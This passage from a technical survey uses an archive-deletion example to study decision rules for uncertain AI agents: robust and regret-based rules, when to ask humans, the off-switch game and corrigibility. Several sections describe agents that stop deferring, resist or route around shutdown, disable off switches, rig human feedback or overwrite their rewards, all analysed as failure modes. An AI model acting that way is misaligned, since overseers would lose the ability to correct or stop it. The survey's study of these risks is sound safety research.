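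The coin also protects the owner only on average. Once it has landed on Delete, deletion scores −0.31 under the assistant's rule, while tossing again scores 0, so an assistant free to reconsider would toss the coin forever. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, an option assigns a lottery to each state of the world, so the lottery comes after the state. An agent that tosses its coin first has to commit to following the result.

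A worst-case regret rule can make the change gradual. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an imagined adversary change the mean rewards of the possible answers by a total of at most δ. They measure regret against the best policy for the changed rewards. For a policy that gives answer i with probability π_i and mean reward r_i, they prove that the worst-case regret is

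δ + max_i (r_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r_i

The adversary spends its whole budget on an answer that looks good but that the policy seldom gives. With two answers whose rewards differ by g, the policy does best by making r_i − δπ_i equal for both. It then gives the better answer with probability

½ + g/(2δ)

up to a maximum of 1. In the archive without storage, g is 0.4 at p = 0.51. With δ = 1, the chance of deletion is 0.7, and at p = 0.49 it is 0.3. The jump has become a slope that runs from p = 0.475 to p = 0.525.

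When the agent maximises worst-case value, the same adversary lowers the reward of whichever action the agent takes most often, and the policy jumps. The agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability while g is below δ, and always takes the better-looking one once g exceeds δ. Wang and colleagues call this rule over-pessimistic because the agent ignores which action looks better when g is below δ. Randomising therefore softens the flip only if the agent's rule makes intermediate mixtures worthwhile.

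### Cautious agents in small simulated tasks

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied minimax regret to agents that know only upper and lower bounds on each reward. If the chosen policy has a worst-case regret of 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5 under any reward function within the bounds, and this guarantee requires no prior.

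Minimax regret is harder to compute than the best worst-case value, which an agent can find by planning backwards one step at a time. Planning this way for regret would let the adversary that picks the reward function change it at each step, making the adversary too powerful. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a short list of reward functions, add the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and repeat. The exact calculation was practical only for small tasks, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

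They compared choosing policies by worst-case regret with choosing them by worst-case value on 20 random tasks, each with 10 states and 5 actions. After computing a policy, the agent asked whether one particular reward was above the midpoint of its bounds, then used the answer to tighten them. When the agent also used the regret calculation to choose its questions, worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about rewards remaining. Policies chosen by regret lost much less true reward than those chosen by worst-case value. The regret-based method soon had the better worst-case value too, because its questions were more useful.

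A larger task, sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 state-action pairs. Worst-case regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered only 12% of the pairs with the regret-based method, compared with 68% with the method based on worst-case value.

Tail risk allows a compromise between caution and expected value. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy with the highest value of

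λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × average of the worst tail

If the tail contains only a policy's worst value, this is the ε-contamination formula with ε = 1 − λ. Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that ages in four stages. At each stage, the agent could replace parts or do nothing. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior in which doing nothing carried a small penalty on average but occasionally a very large one, and used the worst 1% as the tail.

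At λ = 1 the agent never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values produced policies with slightly lower expected return but much better returns in the tail. The agent hedged by randomising, as the assistant did by flipping a coin.

In a second test, one demonstration showed a route across white squares but gave little information about red ones. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the worst 5% as the tail. Two fully cautious agents took different routes because they measured the tail differently. The agent that maximised only its own tail value took a shortcut through a red square, since white squares might also have low rewards. The agent that measured its tail relative to the demonstrator avoided red squares altogether.

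This method does not remove the flip. It solves a linear programme in which the probabilities of the sampled rewards appear only in the objective. Changing them changes the direction of the search but not the solid being searched, so the best policy still jumps from corner to corner. Some of these corners are now randomised policies. (A later version, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends the method to continuous states and actions.)

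Karwowski and colleagues define the uncertainty by an angle. If the true reward function, written as a vector, is at most an angle θ from the learned one and has the same length, the policy with the best worst case maximises

(visits along the learned reward) − tan θ × (visits at right angles to it)

The worst reward function in the set penalizes the part of the policy's visits that is perpendicular to the learned reward, so the rule discourages visits that don't increase the learned reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved this result but did not test it as a training method.

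The rule would not help the archive assistant. At p = 0.51 the mean reward is 0.2 for Delete and −0.2 for Keep, and at p = 0.49 the two values swap. Mean reward vectors on either side of p = 0.5 point in opposite directions, however close the two beliefs are. With only these two actions, the sideways part is the same for every mixture, so the rule still flips at exactly p = 0.5.

They tested a related method that stops training as soon as further gains could be harmful under some reward function within the angle. Across 30,400 simulated cases, ordinary training eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3%. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle.

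### Pessimism in training language models

Developers can apply the same ideas to an ensemble of reward models. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that covers the common ways of combining the scores. An adversary may change the distribution of an answer's score, at a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence. The answer's pessimistic score is then

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over the ensemble. As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), which matches the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance.

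In Hahami and colleagues' example of eight favourable reward models and two unfavourable ones, suppose the scores are 5 and 0 respectively. The mean is 4. The pessimistic score is about 1.6 at β = 1 and about 0.3 at β = 0.2. The bell-curve formula works badly for such a divided ensemble. At β = 0.2 it gives −6, lower than any of the ten scores. They nevertheless recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because higher-order features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance, which already has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

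They apply the formula to one answer at a time, so it misses the benefit of hedging between answers. If the archive assistant applied it to whole randomised policies, setting the derivative to zero would give a chance of deletion of

½ + (β/40) log(p/(1 − p))

limited to between 0 and 1. At β = 10 this chance moves from 0.49 to 0.51 as the belief does. This is a cautious rule that removes the jump. Without randomisation, the assistant would have to choose a single action, and the boundaries would return.

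Wang and colleagues turned their regret rule into a training method that adds a bonus to the reward for certain sampled answers. A stronger "gold" reward model, which the policy never trained on, stood in for human judgement. The highest gold score during training was 1.43 for the regret rule, 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO (an older training algorithm) and 0.79 for the rule based on worst-case value. Optimising for the worst case therefore worked less well than ignoring the uncertainty. These scores measure answer quality, not how far a small change in reward would move each policy.

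The budget δ still has to be chosen carefully, because as it grows, the regret rule approaches a policy that gives every possible answer equally often, and for a language model nearly all of those answers are nonsense. Wang and colleagues adjust the budget during training according to how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

Other recent work builds caution into different parts of training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates its regularisation method to pessimism over a confidence set of reward weights, assuming that rewards are linear in fixed features. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses uncertainty sets when optimising the policy. It also describes a max-min method that learns a mixture of reward models to represent people with different preferences. The worst case there comes from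 disagreement between people, which more data about each person would not remove.

### Too cautious to act

A wide credal set can stop the agent from ever acting. If the assistant contaminates its final belief with ε above 0.51, it never deletes the files, even when its base belief gives probability 1 to the owner wanting them gone. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* similarly objects that the pure worst-case rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence. Inaction can also be dangerous, as in Brown and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

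Defenders of cautious rules can reply that this is a reason to use a smaller set. Brown and colleagues' λ lets the designer do so gradually, and their factory example suggests that a little caution can lower expected reward only slightly. The designer can also apply ε to the prior, so that evidence can overcome it. In the earlier example with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.04, five observations raised the flip radius to 0.77 for the choice to delete rather than keep.

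The more difficult objection is that someone has to choose the set, and the decision may be as sensitive to that choice as it was to the belief. The assistant at p = 0.51 changes its policy at ε = 0.039, and its evidence doesn't determine whether ε should be above or below that value. Designers can at least calculate the decision for a range of ε values. This works well if storage is best across most of the range, but not if equally reasonable values lead to opposite decisions.

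### Evidence that makes the agent abandon its plan

Another problem is dilation, in which evidence widens the agent's range of beliefs. Suppose every belief in the assistant's set gives H1 a probability of 0.7. The box of files has a tag that is equally likely to be red or blue. The colour may be related to the owner's wishes, but the assistant doesn't know how. After a red tag, the probability of H1 could be any number a from 0.4 to 1, and after a blue tag it would be 1.4 − a, so that the two always average 0.7.

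Before looking at the tag, the assistant prefers to delete the files, which has an expected value of 4. After seeing either colour, it has to consider every probability from 0.4 to 1. Delete's worst expected value is then −2 and Keep's is −10, so the assistant chooses storage, which has a value of −0.2. It knows in advance that it will do this whatever the colour, so by its own rule it should give up as much as 4.2 points to avoid looking. An agent with a single belief would never give up points to avoid free information, because it could ignore it.

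One solution is to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. The plan "look at the tag, then delete anyway" is still worth 4. A plan that deletes the files only after a red tag and keeps them after a blue one could be worth as little as −6, so an assistant that commits in advance ignores the tag. Brown et al. and Wang et al. use methods that choose a policy in advance like this. But the commitment is hard to maintain if developers retrain the agent or if it replans after each observation, because the new calculation starts from the wider set.

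Another solution is to enlarge the original set of beliefs until the assistant's choices before and after the evidence agree. The set would then have to include a belief that gives H1 a probability of 0.4 after either a red or a blue tag. Under that belief, H1 also has a probability of 0.4 before the assistant looks at the tag, although the assistant was sure that the figure was 0.7. Its choices become consistent because it guards against a possibility it had ruled out. Regan and Boutilier avoided a similar mistake by not letting the adversary choose a new reward function at each step.

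The status quo rule avoids the problem if the status quo is the assistant's existing plan. Neither Keep nor storage is better than Delete across the whole range of probabilities from 0.4 to 1, so the assistant continues with the deletion. But if the status quo is that the files stay where they are, the assistant deletes them if it decides before seeing the tag and keeps them if it decides afterwards.

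## When should the agent ask or hand over the decision?

An agent has the most to gain from asking someone when it is near a decision boundary. At p = 0.51, the archive assistant expects to score 0.2 by deleting the files, but it would score 10 if the owner first told it the truth. No cautious or randomised rule comes close to that score, because such rules add no information. But questions take up the owner's time, answers can be wrong, and the agent relies on its own belief to decide whether to ask, so the choice between asking and acting has decision boundaries too.

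### The price of a question

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer raises the agent's expected score, as the agent estimates it before hearing the answer. For a perfect answer, this is the expected value of perfect information, which in the archive is

10 − |20p − 10|

The second term is the assistant's expected score if it doesn't ask. The answer is worth 10 at p = 0.5, 9.8 at p = 0.51, 6 at p = 0.7 and 1 at p = 0.95. With two candidate rewards, the value of a perfect answer is always highest at a decision boundary. The expected score of an agent that will learn the truth is a straight line in p, and the value of the answer is the height of that line above the upper envelope of the actions' expected scores. The envelope bends only at decision boundaries, so the gap reaches its maximum at one of them. If cold storage is available and worth 2, the value stays at 8 between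 the two boundaries, p = 0.4 and p = 0.6.

Suppose each question takes one point off the score for the owner's time. Asking is then worth 9 at every belief, so the assistant asks whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95. If a question takes off c points, the band runs from c/20 to 1 − c/20, and it disappears when c reaches 10. With p at either 0.49 or 0.51, the assistant now asks and then does what the owner wants. The policy still flips at the edges of the band. When p rises past 0.95 and the assistant stops asking, its score rises by 1 under H1 and falls by 19 under H2. That fall is nearly as large as the change at the old flip, but H2 has only a 5% chance of being true at that belief.

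When 1,000 files all depend on the same hypothesis, asking one question still subtracts only one point, but the answer is worth 1,000 times as much. The assistant should therefore ask at any belief below 0.99995. Because the files share a hypothesis, a small shift in belief can flip the decision on all of them at once, but one answer can also settle all of them.

Asking is worthwhile over a narrower band of p if the owner can make mistakes. If the answer is wrong with probability e, an assistant that follows it scores 10(1 − 2e) on average, or 8 at e = 0.1. This is better than deleting at once only if p is below 1 − e, which is 0.9 here. Above that, deleting is still the better choice even if the owner answers "keep", so asking can't change the decision and has no value.

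A system that evaluates questions one at a time can therefore stop asking too early. At p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, a single answer is worth nothing, but two independent answers are together worth 0.62 points, because two answers in favour of keeping would lower p to 0.19.

An agent that maximises expected value never expects to do worse by getting free information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out I. J. Good's 1967 proof of this. After each possible answer, the agent's best option is at least as good as the one it would have chosen without asking, so the average over answers can't be lower. The proof assumes that the agent is certain to update its belief correctly, and that asking changes neither its options nor what the person wants. The result doesn't hold for some cautious rules, such as the one that led the assistant to avoid looking at a coloured tag.

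### Which question to ask

A reward-learning agent can usually choose among many questions. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) adapted a method that picks questions whose answers eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. If every answer were correct and halved the list, ten questions would narrow 1,000 candidates to one. The paper proved that, under suitable conditions, its method converges exponentially fast in the number of answers. This was the first such bound for inverse reinforcement learning with active queries.

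Many methods instead have the agent ask when it is most uncertain, which can waste questions. The assistant is most uncertain at p = 0.5, but if a wrongful deletion is worth −100, a perfect answer is worth 10 there and 16.9 at the decision boundary, near p = 0.85.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse failure, in which an agent can query the same uninformative state forever. One earlier method requests demonstrations where the expert's next actions are hardest to predict. If two actions are equally good, the expert chooses between them at random, so the choice stays unpredictable and the agent can keep asking about it. An archive assistant with this rule might keep asking in which order to delete the files, even though the order doesn't matter.

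Brown and colleagues' risk-aware method, ActiveVaR, has the agent ask for help where a mistake could do the most damage. The agent samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates how much its current policy would lose under each one, starting from each state. For each state, it takes the loss that only 5% of samples exceed, then asks the expert what to do in the state where this loss is highest. It stops asking when the highest loss falls below a threshold, such as 5% of the best achievable return.

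In one simulated gridworld, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. A rival method, ARC, has people mark the good and bad parts of a robot's behaviour and chooses its queries by information gain. It learned more per query than ActiveVaR, but took 866 seconds to choose each one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

In the archive, ActiveVaR would stop asking at about p = 0.95, when the 20-point loss from a wrong deletion falls outside the 95% of samples it considers. If each question deducts one point, a value-of-information rule would stop at the same place. But ActiveVaR would also stop there if a wrong deletion were worth −1,000,000, because it ignores the size of losses less likely than 5%.

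Bajgar and colleagues add that the state with the highest possible loss may not be the best place to ask, because the mistake may come later on the route. Their method selects demonstrations that reveal the most about whether the current policy's action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong by more than a set amount. It aims for a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, and is the first active method with such a guarantee for experts who make mistakes. The guarantee assumes that the agent knows how often the experts make mistakes.

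Recent simulations also favour questions close to a boundary. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared three ways of choosing questions and counted how many each needed before the learned model mispredicted only 10% of preferences:

| How the system chose questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Most information about the reward | 563 |
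| Near unresolved preference boundaries | 413 |

With many dimensions, the information rule eventually needed more questions than random choice. The researchers suggest that it selected questions on which the sampled rewards disagreed only because they extrapolated differently in regions where the data provide little information.

The information rule can still work well when the agent can identify which parts of the reward are missing. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. Choosing the pairs by information gain automatically directs the questions towards features that earlier evidence left uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made both the information rule and ActiveVaR practical in Lunar Lander, where each clearly beat random queries.

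The effort of answering questions depends on their form as well as their number. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a system ask people to rank items or pick an example instead of labelling one item at a time. By choosing the question with the most information per unit of annotation cost, they cut learning time by more than 57% on a word-sentiment classification task. The task did not involve rewards, but the same calculation applies to an assistant that can ask about either one file or the whole archive.

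### The off-switch game

An agent can also hand over the decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once.

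A rational human approves the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. On its own, the robot would act if the mean of U were positive and switch off otherwise. Its gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's belief gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If that belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain equals σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. With σ = 1, the gain is 0.399 at a mean of 0 but only 0.0085 at a mean of 2.

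Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. For a positive mean, the gain becomes

E[max(−U, 0)] − e × E[|U|]

The human prevents the harm in the first term but causes a loss of |U| with each mistake. The robot defers only if e is smaller than the ratio of the two averages:

| Mean of U (σ = 1) | Gain from deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
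|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.013% |

An agent therefore stops deferring once its belief crosses a threshold. If the human is wrong 5% of the time, the robot defers when the mean of its belief is 1.13 and acts alone when it is 1.15. In the archive example, with the same error rate, the assistant hands over the decision at p = 0.94 and deletes the files without asking at p = 0.96. Raising the penalty for a wrongful deletion to 100 moves this threshold to about p = 0.99.

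When the robot's belief shifts just enough that it stops deferring, it expects to lose almost nothing. But it also loses the human's protection against a badly wrong belief. If the action is really worth −10, the robot takes it one time in twenty while it defers and every time once it stops.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. For a bell-shaped belief they proved that the gain is

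σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random, like lightning strikes. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a fallible human, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone.

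In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't get the right amount of deference just by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Listening without obeying

Neth shows that even a small error rate can stop a robot from deferring to its owner. In his example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, and it thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the owner's answers are misleading, the robot expects to do better by booking without asking. An answer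 could be misleading because the robot misheard it, or because the owner is lying or mistaken about their own wishes.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers has to accept a refusal, whereas one that only learns the owner's answer can ignore it. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while learning the answer is worth exactly 40 because the robot will book regardless of what the owner says. An agent with an incentive to ask may therefore still disobey the answer.

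Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior shouldn't follow an answer it has good reason to distrust. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to write down the right reward function, and if they must write down the right prior instead, they face the original difficulty again. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill, as with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

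In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the best case for occasional disobedience. In their model, a human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on its posterior mean reward, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does strictly better unless the two robots always act alike, which happens only if the human never errs. For instance, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

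The result depends on the robot's model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten true features, a robot whose model omitted features the human cares about obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model that is too complex.

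They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing only that order. If the match is poor, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The test requires the robot to act on the reward function that makes the orders most probable. A robot that uses its posterior mean may reject even a sensible first order, because its prior can outweigh the evidence.

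### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which asking the human doesn't help at all. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, the robot's reward function contains an unknown parameter that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses the sign of one term. When the parameter is 1 and the sign is wrong, the robot expects 54 points from an action that is actually worth −50 points to the human.

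The robot is uncertain about the parameter but not the sign. With the wrong sign, it rates the harmful action above the safe one at either value of the parameter, so no order can change its choice, including an instruction to shut down. These cases occur 5% of the time and lower the human's average result by 2.5 points. The human never gains more than 2 points from the game, so they do better not to use the robot.

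The value of information calculated from the robot's belief is zero here, although the human's instruction would prevent a loss of 50. The same happens in the archive if the owner wants the files passed to a colleague and the assistant has never considered this. An assistant at p = 0.99 sees little reason to ask, and a question that allows only "delete" or "keep" wouldn't reveal that the owner wants something else.

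Carey then tests a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now earn 1 point when the robot works and lose nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown command isn't available, it takes that route.

A large reward for shutting down has the opposite fault, because it makes a robot that works properly shut down too. Another proposal, *utility indifference*, gives a robot that is stopped exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's version, this leaves the robot indifferent once it reaches the place where it can be stopped. It will go there and let the human stop it if avoiding the place would bring slightly less reward, but it will stay away if doing so would bring slightly more, for example because it can reuse the button's parts. Utility indifference therefore puts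 the robot on a decision boundary, where Xu's theorems show that an arbitrarily small change in reward can reverse its choice.

Carey also objects to the test for missing features. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and then does harm at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never obeys a shutdown order again.

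### An agent with nothing left to learn

As an agent learns, it has less reason to defer, even if its posterior is correct. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent uncertain about its goal does better to avoid shutdown, observe people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the goal it has inferred. A capable agent may foresee this and resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

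Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the robot's only source of information about U is the human's decision about the off switch. If the robot had other sources, they note, it might disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere and then decide for itself.

An agent has reason to defer to people only if it believes that what they do is linked to what is good for them. An agent that believes this can also learn by watching them, so designers can't secure deference by making the goal impossible to learn from observation. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't help either, because the agent then maximises the mean reward.

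An agent that stops deferring does no harm if its final belief is right. An assistant that has correctly learned to remove old files gains nothing from asking about each one. The danger is a prior or model of human behaviour that leads the agent to the wrong reward however much evidence arrives. For example, the assistant whose owner decided file by file usually ended up, by chance, with odds of at least 256 to 1 on one hypothesis. At those odds, it would defer only to an owner it thought was wrong less than once in 257 answers. Uncertainty about the reward can delay the consequences of a bad learning procedure, but the agent still needs a good one.

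### When the agent can influence the answer

Good's theorem also assumes that a question reveals what the person wants without changing it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents whose actions affect which reward function they learn. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent can change the reward function it expects to learn on average. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the true reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change.

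In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In a small gridworld, money is worth 10 under the banker reward, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each move costs 0.1. The agent gives each reward a weight of one half until it reaches a parent, whose answer determines which reward applies.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns not to ask and takes the money at once for a nominal score of 4.9, because it still gives the banker reward half the weight. Its true score is −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 by collecting the stethoscope. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, which lowers its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

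An ordinary Bayesian agent would make neither mistake, since it would already believe any answer it could predict with certainty. The mistakes come from a rule that treats the official answer as defining the goal rather than as evidence about it. Some systems may come close to following this rule when developers keep retraining them on feedback that the systems themselves affect. Near a decision boundary, a slight influence on that feedback is enough to change the policy. If an assistant could score more under H1 than under H2, it would benefit from asking "Shall I clear out these useless files?" instead of a neutral question.

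A process can also be unriggable and still lead the agent to ask the wrong person. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, but only the mother's answer is correct. Neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the agent can't shift the average result by choosing whom to ask. It asks the father because he is closer, and gets a nominal score of 5.2 but a true score of 2.45. Asking the mother would have given a true score of 5.0.

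Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by a counterfactual, such as the reward that people would have written down if they had never switched the agent on. The agent's actions cannot alter that reward, and using it removed all these failures in the gridworld. But designers have to specify the counterfactual precisely in advance, and they give up the ability to correct the goal later. The researchers warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

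### Taking the decision out of the agent's hands

In the calculations above, the agent judges whether a human is worth consulting. Designers can instead require it to consult one before certain actions, but in the archive example this can lower the expected score. Suppose the owner is wrong 2% of the time, asking a question subtracts one point, and the assistant is 99% sure that the files should be deleted. The assistant estimates that deleting them at once is worth 9.8 points and that asking and obeying is worth 8.6.

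The rule therefore loses 1.2 points whenever the assistant's confidence is justified. If the belief is worthless, meaning H1 is no more likely than H2, deleting at once is worth 0 points and asking is worth 8.6. The rule is a net gain if more than about one in eight of these confident beliefs is worthless. Designers who can't rule that out have a reason to require a question even when the agent would otherwise act without asking.

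Such a rule works only if the agent has no reason to bypass it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify. The agent it is attached to should have some incentive to keep the module intact, even when the agent's reward function or prior is wrong. How to give the agent that incentive remains an open problem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a single reward can't, in general, make an agent defer. If the agent can overwrite its reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything the task offers, a reward maximiser has reason to do that rather than accept shutdown, which is worth zero. The paper proposes ranking several reward functions in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. A small shift in belief about the task then can't end deference. As with ranked ethical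 theories, the drawback is that no benefit to the task can justify even a slight loss on a safety requirement.

Another proposal is to let the agent leave some options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this as a requirement for safe assistants, alongside uncertainty about what people want. But the agent still needs a default for when it leaves options unranked, and as with the status quo rule, that default may be an automatic purge.

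Human supervisors also have to meet certain conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an off-switch agent shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, people never request shutdown unnecessarily and the agent knows what they have observed. For example, an owner who has seen a legal notice about the archive may have an excellent reason to stop the deletion, but an assistant that hasn't seen the notice could mistake the order for an error.
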